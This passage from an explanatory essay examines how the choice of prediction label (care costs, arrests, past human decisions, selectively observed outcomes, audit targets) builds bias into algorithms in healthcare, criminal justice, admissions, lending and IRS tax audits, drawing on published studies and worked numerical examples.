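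The software was Impact Pro, which Senate Finance Committee chair Wyden (2024) attributed to Optum, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary. On 25 October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) quotes the company's reply that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". The reply was accurate, but hospitals were using the predictions to find patients who needed care.

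More than four years later, Obermeyer told the same Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). He said many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public health programmes require developers to state exactly what their products predict, and test the predictions on independent data, overall and by group. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests. He also noted that cost labels disadvantage anyone who gets less care than they need, including poorer and rural patients.

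Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reports that in early 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told private insurers offering Medicare plans to check an algorithm for bias before using it. Outsiders have trouble judging how much has changed in practice. Neither UnitedHealth's reply nor Obermeyer's testimony establishes whether a relabelled Impact Pro reached hospitals. A review by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, reports that little is known about how health algorithms affect racial disparities because so many are proprietary.

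### How to test a label

Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the recorded label, and Impact Pro passed that test. Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing the label itself with the methods social scientists use to judge a measurement.

They begin with *test-retest reliability*, which means that repeated measurements agree if the construct has not changed. One experienced New York teacher received an effectiveness score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so a school should not use such scores to decide whom to dismiss. A reliable measure can still be wrong, because a hospital could record every bill correctly and still have a poor measure of need.

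*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts. Here they are applied to care costs as a measure of care needs, partly with the help of the figures from Obermeyer and colleagues:

| Type of validity | Question | Care costs as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| **Face** | Do the values look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more. |
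| **Content** | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because costs also depend on access to care. |
| **Convergent** | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Broadly, but less well when one compares Black and White patients. |
| **Discriminant** | Does it vary with things that it should not? | Yes, costs differ by race among equally ill patients. |
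| **Predictive** | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Yes, but the same predicted cost goes with more illness in Black patients. |
| **Hypothesis** | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | Not always, since it implies that Black patients need less care than equally ill White patients. |
| **Consequential** | What happens when people act on it? | Healthier White patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients. |

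Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. Agreement with another measure can mislead if both have the same flaw. For example, two models that predict cost may agree closely about who needs care because both underestimate the needs of people with poor access to it. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a free software toolkit, has since presented the framework's seven parts as questions for developers, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the framework to examine language models that grade text.

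A designer can combine these questions with the comparisons from the hospital study:

1. List every recorded outcome that could reasonably stand for the construct.
2. Train one model for each outcome, with the same features and method, and use each to select the same number of people from data held back from training.
3. For each list, calculate how much of every outcome it captures and which groups are on it.
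4. Among people with similar scores, compare the groups on outcomes that the model did not predict.
5. For a sample of cases, obtain a better measurement of the construct, even if it would be too expensive to collect for everyone.

The invented city could follow the last two steps by drawing 1,000 old files from the north and 1,000 from the south, all with scores near 0.25. Suppose investigators had recorded 250 overpayments in each set, so the score looks calibrated. Caseworkers then reopen these 500 cases and find that 215 of the northern overpayments were fraud, but only 155 of the southern ones. Files with the same score therefore have a fraud rate of 21.5% in the north and 15.5% in the south. With only 200 files from each area, a gap this large could plausibly have been due to chance.

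The outcome used to check the algorithm may also be biased. A count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, and these may be more common among people who have trouble getting care. If so, the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the real difference. Blood tests are a useful second check because they measure severity directly, but results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

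Comparing error rates is less useful when models predict different labels. Watson-Daniels and colleagues ask how one should weigh a high false positive rate for one label against a low rate for another when the right label is in doubt. Comparing who would be selected is simpler. Their free software identifies the people who would be selected under any weighting of the candidate labels. When they selected the top 10% of patients in the synthetic data, more than half of the places went to the same people under every weighting of the three labels. A hospital could enrol these patients with more confidence and review the others more carefully.

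The choice of label also mattered more than the choice among models of similar accuracy. Watson-Daniels and colleagues report that changing the weights on the three labels could alter the selection decision for nearly 5% of cases. Choosing a different, nearly as accurate model for the same label could alter roughly 1% to 2%. (The formulas they cite for these figures use different denominators, so the comparison is only approximate.)

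*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) is an online hiring simulator that lets people without a technical background try such a comparison. Users define a "good" employee twice, by setting the importance of memory, reasoning, attention, processing speed and behavioural restraint. The simulator trains a model on each definition, using real people's cognitive test results, and shows how selection differs by gender, age, education and nationality. The differences are often large, but they are not evidence about real hiring, because the data don't include job performance and the simulator picks its "good" employees partly at random. An employer could adapt the code to its own records, for example to compare a definition based on sales figures with one based on length of service or the judgements of several managers.

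### Arrest as a record of offending

Courts that use risk scores want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the usual label is another arrest. The documentation for COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. Jacobs and Wallach object that this definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. They argue that such a tool can only worsen the effects of racist policing.

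There is ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police often find by deciding where to look. Some researchers therefore prefer to test risk tools against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked whether this solves the problem. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The share of incidents that led to an arrest was:

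| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Murder** | 73% | 67% |
| **Rape** | 27% | 25% |
| **Robbery** | 36% | 19% |
| **Aggravated assault** | 62% | 44% |
| **Simple assault** | 57% | 43% |
| **All** | 56% | 42% |

In these records, police arrested White offenders more often than Black offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drug offences. Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders.

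Differences in local arrest rates could distort a risk score. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, both have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault in the next two years. At the local arrest rates, the chance of a recorded arrest is about 10% in Memphis and 22% in Nashville. A model trained to predict arrest could rate the Nashville resident as twice as dangerous, which would be accurate for arrests but not for assaults. A model trained on both cities without data on where people lived would tend to underestimate offending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis.

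Fogliato and colleagues cannot say why police in areas with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. Departments may also record crimes differently. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the link between race and arrest was weak for most offences, and its direction depended on which incidents they included. Police records also miss most violent crime. In a 2019 national survey, victims said they had reported about two in five violent incidents to the police.

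These findings complicate Jacobs and Wallach's argument. Arrest is a poor measure of offending, but the direction of its bias depends on the offence and the place. A designer who assumed that arrests always overstate offending by Black people could make a violence score less accurate by correcting it in the wrong direction. Comparing the score with another tool that also predicts arrest would not reveal the mistake.

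A score that combines all violent rearrests in one label may also underestimate the danger from sex offenders, because arrests for rape are much rarer than arrests for assault. Designers can instead predict one type of offence at a time, as some tools already do for violence between partners. That would not correct for differences between cities, or for the past arrests that such models often use as features. Researchers cannot make these corrections with the police data that Fogliato and colleagues used either, because the data have no identifier for following an offender over time. Until a court has better data, it should describe the score as an estimated chance of arrest.

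## When the labels are past human decisions or incomplete records

An arrest record or a hospital bill documents an event, but employers, universities and online platforms often have only a record of someone's opinion, such as a manager's decision to hire, an admissions officer's score or a moderator's ruling on a post. Other institutions record real outcomes, but only for the people they selected. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. In both situations, a bad model can pass the usual test, which compares its predictions with records held back from training.

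### Why the test misses the fault

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and half of each group could do the job well. Past managers accepted all 50 capable men but only 30 of the capable women, and rejected everyone else. When tested against those decisions, a model that copies the managers perfectly scores 100%, while a model that picks all 100 capable applicants scores 90%, because the managers rejected 20 of the women it picks. If the company goes by test scores, it will choose the model that copies the managers.

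Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal whether the labels are biased. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label bias fundamentally unobservable in purely observational data, since a gap between groups could come from biased labels or from a real difference. To measure the harm biased labels do, researchers can instead start with labels they are willing to trust and deliberately add errors to them.

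### An artificial advantage for men

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, did this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then added an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracted an average of *b* points from women's, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5.

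They converted the CVs, essays, letters and transcripts into *text embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The numbers capture much of the content, but no single number has a clear meaning. They left out each applicant's recorded gender, but this made little difference because a simple model could infer gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6% (guessing would get 50%).

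To measure bias, they borrowed a method from field experiments in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They used language models to produce a male and a female version of each application, with different names, pronouns, titles and similar details. The bias is the average difference between the scores that the trained model gives the two versions. It has two parts:

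bias = bias with correct labels + label gap × how far the inputs reveal gender

In symbols:

bias = bias₀ + (B_m − B_f) × (π_m − π_f)

Here B_m and B_f are the average errors in the labels of men and women. π_m is the average probability, given the inputs, that the male version of an application comes from a man, and π_f is the average probability that the female version comes from a man. The model reproduces none of the label gap if the inputs reveal nothing about gender, because π_m then equals π_f, and all of it if they reveal gender perfectly, because π_m − π_f is then 1. The formula assumes that the error depends only on gender, so it would not hold exactly if officers marked down female engineers more than other women.

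For these embeddings the difference was 0.91, so the model reproduces 1.82 points of the 2-point label gap when *b* is 1, and 4.55 points of the 5-point gap when *b* is 2.5. The researchers then simulated admitting the top 20% by predicted score. When men's advantage was largest, almost no women got in, and the admitted class had lower original scores because weaker men had replaced stronger women.

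### When missing information looks like label bias

The first term of the formula was not zero either. Even with the original scores as labels, the model rated the female version of an application 0.64 points higher on average, though the margin of error was wide, at 0.56. The officers showed no such preference. After adjusting for qualifications, their scores favoured men by only 0.17 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that the embeddings missed something the officers valued and women had more often, so the model used signs of being female as a stand-in for it. When they gave the model fuller information, including past academic performance, the bias almost disappeared.

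An internal hiring tool at Amazon penalised CVs containing terms like "women's". The penalty could have come from biased past hiring, which is the usual explanation. Isley and colleagues point out that a model could also learn it from fair decisions if its inputs left out job-relevant facts that correlate with gender. They do not claim to know which happened at Amazon. A designer needs to find out the cause, because better labels will not fix a problem that comes from missing inputs.

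### Redaction, rubrics and other remedies

Removing explicit cues from the text does not fully hide an applicant's gender. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other cues with neutral wording, a model could still infer gender with an AUC of 81.3%. Redaction also makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so an audit that compares them will always measure zero bias, even though a model can still pass on the label bias through subtler patterns in the text.

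Another approach, *orthogonalisation*, adjusts the embeddings so that none of the numbers correlates with gender. This pushes the gender mix of the admitted class towards that of the applicants, which is unfair to whichever group has the stronger applicants. *Marginalisation* averages the model's predictions for the male and female versions. It also brings the measured bias to zero, but here it removed the 0.64 points that had made up for missing information about women.

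Isley and colleagues prefer to start from a list of what should count. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 items, 335 of them from transcripts, such as grades in calculus or microeconomics. A language model filled in the rubric for each applicant, and a statistical model learned from the scores how much each item should count. (Having a language model score people directly is a different design, with its own problems.) The rubric features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 61.7%), and the measured bias was close to zero however large the advantage for men. Of all the methods, this one admitted the most gender-balanced classes and those with the highest original scores. Models that used the embeddings as well as the rubric picked up the bias again.

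The study covers one programme, simulates the bias, and treats the officers' scores as the truth. The results for who was admitted were similar when the researchers gave the advantage to White applicants, and when they used first-year grades in quantitative courses instead of officers' scores. A rubric helps less when the bias concerns something on it. When the researchers rewarded business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the rubric models still showed almost no measured gender bias. But the classes they selected became weaker as the advantage grew, and eventually weaker than those selected with embeddings. Writing the rubric also took several rounds of work with the officers, which may be too much for a smaller institution.

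### When fewer inputs give better predictions

The formula implies that biased labels do most harm when the inputs reveal group membership. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, found this pattern in seven public datasets. They took people in the disadvantaged group whose label would bring a benefit, such as a diagnosis or a good credit rating, and changed a share of those labels in the training data. They left the test data alone. For each group they then measured the share of people with the beneficial label whom the model recognised. These are some of the gaps between groups, in percentage points:

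| Data and groups | How well inputs reveal the group (AUC) | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-rays, men and women** | 99.8% | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| **Census incomes, men and women** | 93.5% | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| **COMPAS, White and Black defendants** | 69.4% | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| **Census employment, White people and others** | 68.2% | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In the income data, the changed labels did less harm when the researchers removed the inputs most closely linked to gender. Leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data made little difference to the gap in most of the datasets, but in the income data the gap between men and women rose from 8 points to 21. Collecting more records about a group is therefore no substitute for checking its labels. The test labels were clean only in that nobody had altered them, and the COMPAS labels still had the faults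 of arrest records.

Removing an input can also make a model better at predicting what its designer cares about. Suppose police make an arrest for 40% of offences in the east of a city and 20% in the west, and one person from each side has two past arrests. This suggests about 5 past offences for the eastern resident and 10 for the western one. If people's offending tends to move halfway back towards an average of 6, the eastern resident will then commit about 5.5 offences, leading to 2.2 arrests, and the western resident about 8, leading to 1.6. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and district will rate the eastern resident as the greater risk, which is correct for arrests but wrong for offences. Without the district, it will give both the same score, which is still wrong for offences, but less so.

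Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, turn this into a rule for deciding whether a model that already uses inputs X should also use an input Z. The designer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it rises with the label Y′ but falls with the true outcome Y, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in Z. The designer can measure how Z relates to Y′ in the existing data, but needs some better labels or an assumption to determine how it relates to Y. If the label differs from the truth only by random error, extra inputs generally help. That fits the earlier diabetes example, where including race improved the prediction of a label that was probably close to the truth.

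Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on the synthetic version of Obermeyer's hospital data. They compared a model that predicted costs from 150 inputs with one that used only 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and more Black patients. Changing the label is a more direct remedy if the hospital has a better one. Otherwise, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare sets of inputs.

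The admissions study also shows how the ordinary test would lead to the wrong choice here. Models with embeddings predicted the altered scores better than rubric models did, but they predicted the original scores less well. A university that had only the altered scores would have picked the models with embeddings.

### Asking labellers for facts or for judgements

When organisations pay people to create labels, the wording of the question matters, even if two versions should logically produce the same labels. For example, a platform that bans obscene comments could ask labellers whether a comment contains obscene language and count every yes as a violation, or it could show them the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it.

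*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people's answers produced more violations when they were asked only factual questions about an item than when they were asked whether it broke a rule. The researchers wrote four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. For each code they collected 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled each item under each version of the question. The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the factual labellers what the assessment was for did not remove the difference. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

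Models trained on the factual labels were harsher too, wrongly reporting more violations than models trained on direct judgements. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. These were small image and text models, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems, but the human labels differed before any model was trained. The labellers were all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, applying made-up rules, so experienced moderators' factual labels and direct judgements might differ less.

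Balagopalan and colleagues asked dataset producers to publish the questions they put to labellers. Similarly, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations published in December 2024, says that a dataset's documentation should state who chose the labels, how they produced them and which labels are at high risk of bias. In the 2026 admissions rubric, the language model reports facts about an applicant, but the weights on those facts come from the officers' judgements, given as overall scores, so no single fact settles the decision.

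### Outcomes that nobody observed

Selective labels are a problem even when every recorded outcome is correct. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a lender wants to know P(Y | X), the chance that an applicant with recorded facts X will default. From its data, it can estimate P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance among applicants whom loan officers approved. The two differ if officers also relied on information not in the file, such as a conversation with the applicant. Similar gaps occur in hiring, laboratory testing and content moderation, according to the survey in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

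D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. He could check a model where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made those loans and the company knew who had repaid. He couldn't check it where it was more lenient, because those loans had never been made.

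Suppose a lender's model would approve 6,500 of 10,000 past applicants. Loan officers approved 5,500 of these, and 440 defaulted. The officers turned down the other 1,000. If all of those would have repaid, the default rate under the model would be 440 ÷ 6,500, or 6.8%. If all would have defaulted, it would be 1,440 ÷ 6,500, or 22.2%. This range is called a *bound*, and calculating it requires no assumption about the missing outcomes. Its width depends on how many applicants the model would approve that the officers refused.

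An explicit assumption can narrow the range. Suppose approved applicants with the same recorded facts as these 1,000 refused applicants defaulted at a rate of 12%, and the lender assumes the refused applicants would have defaulted at between one and two times that rate. The model's default rate would then be between 8.6% and 10.5%. The lender can vary the assumption to see when its conclusion changes.

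Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, applied this method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. If unfunded applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as funded ones with the same recorded facts, a credit score had an AUC of 0.603 for applicants with above-median incomes and 0.616 for the rest. When the researchers allowed the unfunded applicants' default rate to be up to 25% higher, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.567 to 0.653 for the higher-income group and from 0.581 to 0.654 for the rest, so the bank could not tell which group the score ranked better. A fairness audit that covered only funded loans would not have shown this uncertainty.

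Sometimes the lender can learn whether refused applicants would have repaid by lending to some of them at random. If it lends to 200 of the 1,000 refused applicants and 40 default, it can estimate the model's overall default rate at 9.8%, and fairly confidently place it between 9% and 11%, but it loses money on those 40 loans. Tax agencies get similar information from random audits. One random sample may not be enough, because once the model makes the decisions, it also determines which outcomes the lender sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation. When the budget for collecting outcomes is limited, *Hidden Tails* (2026) recommends spending it first on the cases where each dollar most reduces uncertainty about the risk.

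Courts can hardly release defendants at random to see how they behave, but they can compare judges. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, so their behaviour can be observed. But *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) concludes that getting an exact answer this way requires overly strong assumptions. Another option is to randomise the advice judges receive and leave the decision to them.

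Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It covered 1,891 cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail, a deposit that the defendant must pay to go free. The court could see which defendants misbehaved after release without cash bail, for example by missing a court date. It could not see which of those given cash bail would have behaved well without it. Their share of all cases is:

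needless bail = share given bail − (share who would misbehave without bail − share released without bail who misbehaved)

The share of people who would misbehave without bail is unknown. But because the cases were assigned at random, it should be the same with and without the score, so it cancels out when the researchers compare the two groups. They could therefore measure the difference in mistakes without knowing the total number in either group.

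The researchers found no significant improvement in judges' decisions when they saw the score. Judges required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without it, while following the score alone would have meant cash bail in more than a third. No defendant in the trial had a decision made by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on how its decisions compared with the judges'. The bounds were narrow enough to show that, counting both kinds of mistake equally, the score alone did worse than the judges for missed court dates and for new violent crime.

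## Ranking by probability, amount or return: the case of tax audits

Even a tax agency with excellent labels has to decide which underpayments to pursue. It can look for the people most likely to owe something, the people likely to owe the most, or the people who are cheapest to catch. Two invented taxpayers show how these objectives differ:

| | Taxpayer A | Taxpayer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of owing tax** | 90% | 30% |
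| **Amount owed, if any** | $500 | $20,000 |
| **Cost of an audit** | $50 | $3,000 |
| **Expected amount (chance × amount)** | $450 | $6,000 |
| **Expected net revenue (after the cost)** | $400 | $3,000 |
| **Expected return per dollar of cost** | $9 | $2 |

Ranking by probability or by return per dollar puts A first. Ranking by expected amount or by net revenue puts B first.

The better choice for raising money depends on whether the agency is short of staff or funds. Suppose thousands of taxpayers resemble A and thousands resemble B. If the agency has enough staff for only 60 audits, auditing Bs brings in $360,000 at a cost of $180,000, while auditing As brings in $27,000 at a cost of $3,000. But if it has only $3,000 to spend, it can audit 60 As and bring in $27,000, or audit one B and expect $6,000. Using the 60 audits on Bs also means auditing more honest people, since about 42 of them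 would owe nothing, compared with 6 of the 60 As.

### Predicting a yes or an amount

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared such objectives using 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014 by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers each year, and these audits came from that sample, so they avoid the problem of selective labels. They check nearly every line of a return but still miss some evasion by people with high incomes.

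They trained each model on three-quarters of the data and used it to rank the rest. They then simulated auditing the top 0.644%, which was the average audit rate in those years. Some models used *classification*, which predicts a category, here whether someone had underreported their tax by more than $200. Others used *regression*, which predicts a quantity, here the amount underreported. The main comparison used the same method for both, a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers also tried a simpler classification model, similar to the kind the IRS has historically used. These are the yearly results, scaled up to all US taxpayers:

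| Ranking | Revenue found | Audits of compliant taxpayers | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability, simpler model** | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| **Probability, random forest** | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| **Amount, random forest** | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| **Actual amount, if the IRS knew it** | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The random forest classifier was very good at finding people who had underreported, but it found only half as much money as the simpler model. Its label was the same for someone who owed $300 and someone who owed $300,000. Its audits fell almost entirely on people with lower-middle and middle incomes and left out the top 20% of earners. The regression model found more than three times as much money as the classifier and shifted audits towards people with high incomes.

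The classifier ignored high earners even though the random audits showed that underreporting becomes more common as income rises. Black and colleagues suggest that underreporting is also harder to predict among high earners. Suppose 60% of a rich group underreport, but nothing in their returns shows which ones, so everyone in the group gets a score of 0.6. Only 30% of a poorer group underreport, but an unusual entry in their returns identifies many of them, and those people score 0.95. An agency that audits fewer than one person in a hundred might then choose only people from the poorer group.

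Under regression, 233 of every 1,000 audits would fall on people who had complied, compared with 35 under the classifier. An agency that cared most about leaving honest taxpayers alone would have a good reason to keep the classifier. Regression would also cost the IRS about six times as much, although the extra $0.42 billion would bring in an extra $7.17 billion.

### Vertical equity

*Vertical equity* means treating people differently in ways that suit relevant differences between them. In public finance, where the idea is central, it concerns how taxes and the burden of enforcing them should vary with income. Black and colleagues argue that the usual fairness measures in machine learning are mostly about *horizontal equity*, which means treating similar people alike.

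Deciding which differences in treatment are appropriate requires a value judgement. Black and colleagues explore the idea that audit rates should rise with income, or at least never fall. In the random audits, people with higher incomes underreported more often, and the highest earners underreported the largest amounts. Audits can also be especially hard on poor households, because the IRS may hold back a refund that they need for rent or car repairs. Yet in 2014, among people with incomes up to $1 million, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than everyone except those earning close to $1 million.

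The researchers tried to correct the classifier by adding fairness rules. They divided taxpayers into ten equal groups by income and tested four rules, with these results:

| Rule added to the random forest classifier | Revenue found | Audits of compliant taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal audit rates in all income groups** | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| **Equal audit rates for noncompliant people in all groups** | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
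| **Equal rates for noncompliant people, and equal rates for compliant people** | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| **Audit rate never falls as income rises** | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |

The first three are standard fairness constraints, which the researchers imposed while training the model. They reduced revenue, two of them drastically, without fully achieving the equality they required. For example, the model trained to equalize audit rates still produced unequal ones. This kind of training applies the constraint to the model's predictions for everyone, but the IRS audits only the highest-ranked people, among whom the constraint may not hold.

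The fourth rule, which applies directly to the choice of audits, reduced revenue by only $50 million but did little to move audits towards the rich. The audit rate was the same for every group from the fourth-lowest upwards, which was just enough to satisfy the rule.

Regression came closer than any of these rules to the audits the IRS would choose if it knew what everyone owed, and it raised the most revenue. Much of the apparent conflict between revenue and vertical equity therefore came from predicting the wrong quantity. Black and colleagues say that a full analysis would also include taxpayers' costs, the deterrent effect of audits, and other policies such as tax rates and penalties, and they don't claim that audit rates should always rise with income.

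### Ranking by return on investment

The comparison so far fixes the number of audits, but an agency may instead have a fixed amount of money. Audits of people in the top income group cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. Black and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with a budget of $125 million, their estimate of the average yearly cost of audits from 2010 to 2014. They compared ranking by the prediction alone with ranking by the prediction divided by the cost of the audit:

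| Random forest model | Revenue, ranked by prediction | Revenue, ranked by prediction per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of underreporting** | $3.7 billion | $19.0 billion |
| **Amount underreported** | $2.2 billion | $21.1 billion |

With so little money, ranking by amount alone did worse than ranking by probability, because the budget went to a small number of expensive audits. Ranking by return per dollar did far better with either model, but nearly all the audits fell on people with low incomes. Better prediction doesn't remove the conflict between revenue and vertical equity here.

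The size of the conflict depends on how the IRS conducts its audits. It checks many low-income taxpayers by post and usually audits richer people in person, which takes more time and expertise. If someone does not reply to a letter, the IRS treats this as an admission and keeps or recovers the money. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits in which up to 75% of people were counted as noncompliant because they had not replied, their mail was undeliverable or their reply was insufficient. The $21.1 billion figure is probably too high, because it combines the cost of these quick checks with the findings of much more thorough random audits.

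This objective also leaves out what an audit costs the taxpayer. Suppose the audit in the opening example costs A $300 in lost work and late bills, and B $1,000 in accountant's fees. Once these costs are counted, the return on A falls to $450 ÷ $350, or about $1.29 per dollar, and the return on B is $6,000 ÷ $4,000, or $1.50, so B now ranks first.

### Unequal audit rates without race in the data

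An objective can also create a racial gap. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not collect data on race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The study has since appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

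Most of the gap involved people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers with low or moderate incomes. The credit is *refundable*, meaning the government pays it even to people who owe no income tax. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. In the researchers' main breakdown, this difference accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall gap. About another 20% arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and claimants faced more audits. Other breakdowns gave different figures, but differences among claimants always contributed at least 32%.

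Computers select most of these audits without using race, so Elzayn and colleagues think deliberate racial discrimination is unlikely. Differences in total underreported tax do not explain the gap either, because Black claimants were audited at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

### Overclaimed credits or total unpaid tax

The main system the IRS used to select EITC claimants for audit, the Dependent Database, looked for people who had claimed refundable credits they were not entitled to, which is narrower than looking for all underreported tax. Suppose one claimant wrongly receives $3,000 in credits for a nephew who lived with her for only five months of the year. Another hides business income, which saves him $15,000 in tax and gets him $2,000 in credits. A system that ranks claimants by overclaimed credits puts her first ($3,000 against $2,000), while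 one that ranks them by total underreported tax puts him first ($17,000 against $3,000).

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate both targets, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%. These were the results:

| How the IRS chooses claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual audits, 2014** | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| **Predicted overclaimed credits** | 2.84% | 1.09% |
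| **Actual overclaimed credits, if known** | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| **Predicted total underreporting** | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| **Actual total underreporting, if known** | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Predicting overclaimed credits produced a gap close to the real one, while predicting total underreporting reversed it. The researchers did not have permission to publish details of the IRS's confidential model, but official documents describe its purpose, and the returns it selects closely match those selected by predicting overclaimed credits. Together, these findings are good evidence that the prediction target was an important cause of the gap.

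The two targets select for different kinds of errors. The random audits found a wrongly claimed dependant, such as a child, on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Such errors can lead to large overclaims of credits. The largest amounts of total unpaid tax came mostly from hidden business income, and the people who hid the most were disproportionately non-Black. Credits have a maximum value, which for the EITC was $6,143 in 2014, but hidden income has no such limit.

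Elzayn and colleagues did not test why errors about dependants are more common among Black claimants, but they suggest that family structure and the eligibility rules both contribute. For example, people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, the difference in audit rates would be 1.08 percentage points instead of the actual 1.96. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether children qualify, and these records are more likely to lack information about the father when the taxpayer is Black. Better data could therefore narrow the gap even if the IRS kept the same target.

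The choice between predicting a yes-or-no outcome and predicting an amount also affects racial disparities in audit selection. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that a model predicting only whether claimants had underreported any tax selected Black taxpayers at higher rates than others, while a model predicting the total amount underreported selected them at lower rates.

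Neither target gives equal audit rates. An agency that ranked claimants by predicted total underreporting would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants, a wider gap than ranking by actual underreporting would produce. It would have to defend this target as a better way to find unpaid tax, and would still need to check the errors in its predictions.

### What changing the target would cost

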